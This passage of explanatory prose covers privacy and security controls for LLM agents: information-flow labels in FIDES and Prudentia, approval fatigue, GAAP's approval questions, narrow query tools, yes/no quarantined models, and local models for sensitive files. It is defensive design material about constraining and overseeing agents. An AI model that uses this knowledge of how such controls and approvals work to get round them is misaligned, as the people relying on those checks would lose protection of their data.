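A person can approve an action that the labels would block, but people who see many approval requests begin to click through them, which Kolluri and colleagues call confirmation fatigue. Their system, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and gives the model information about the labels and policies so that the model can plan around them. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for Prudentia.

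Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a document once, so that one approval can replace ten when an email lists ten jobs for the agent. Kolluri and colleagues deliberately did not offer a similar blanket approval for releasing private data, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the recipient and the situation.

Their figures count approvals for actions, not for reads. GAAP gives a better idea of how many questions a user would face if asked about both. It asked 3.8 questions per task without a memory of earlier answers and 1.5 with one, of which about 0.7 concerned sharing data with the model. Someone who gave an agent 20 tasks a day would therefore answer about 30 questions, although the number should fall as GAAP learns the user's preferences.

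The wording of the question also affects whether the user can answer it sensibly. Zhou and colleagues criticise coding agents for asking users to approve long shell commands when users think in terms of files. With descriptions of its tools, GAAP can ask whether to send `feedback.txt` to one address, instead of whether to share the whole file system with everyone reachable by email. A coding agent could ask whether its provider may receive `config/database.yml` before the harness sends anything. It could limit how often it asks by checking only about files that match a list of sensitive names or contain something a secret scanner recognises, although both methods miss some sensitive files.

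### Narrow queries in place of whole files

An agent that needs one fact from a file often reads the whole file because that is easiest. In the 40-request session, the agent needed only the server name. The developer could block the configuration file and provide a small tool that returns one named setting but refuses to return `password`. The agent would ask for `host`, find the misspelling and propose a correction. The provider would receive the server name 35 times but never the password. As with any deny rule, the developer would also have to keep the password out of test output.

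FIDES can apply the same idea to ordinary text by restricting the form of an answer. For example, to check whether any of three emails contains a meeting request, the main model queries the quarantined model, which can answer only yes or no. The answer's label records this restriction, so a policy can be more lenient with it than with free text. As with subagents that return one fixed word, the harness has to limit repeated questions.

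Narrow queries work less well when the agent does not yet know what is wrong. A developer who reports only that "the login fails" cannot tell the agent that the server name matters. The agent could start with the names of the settings, then request individual values as it rules out causes. This takes more requests than reading the file once, and the agent may miss a problem that depends on two settings together.

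### Local models for sensitive sources

If a model has to read a whole sensitive document, the user can run that model on their own computer or on a server the company controls. The harness can choose the model by each file's sensitivity label. For example, it can send public documentation to a hosted model and a salary file to the local one, which checks for duplicate payments and saves a report for the user. The hosted model then receives only a message that the report is ready.

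This prevents the provider from logging or caching the salaries. It also makes FIDES's quarantined model more useful for privacy, since a local version could read an email and return a yes or no without sending the text anywhere.

Memory limits the choice of model. A model's weights take up roughly the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight, in bytes. At 4 bits each, a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 gigabytes, which fits on many laptops, while one with 400 billion needs about 200 gigabytes. The smaller model may be adequate for finding duplicate payments but not for analysing a complicated contract. Companies with enough hardware can run the larger one, but must then secure its servers and logs themselves.

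The harness must also keep the local model's full answer away from the hosted model, because the answer may quote some of the salaries. Running a model locally does not restrict its tools. If a local agent searches the web for an unusual job title from the salary file, it sends that title to the search company.
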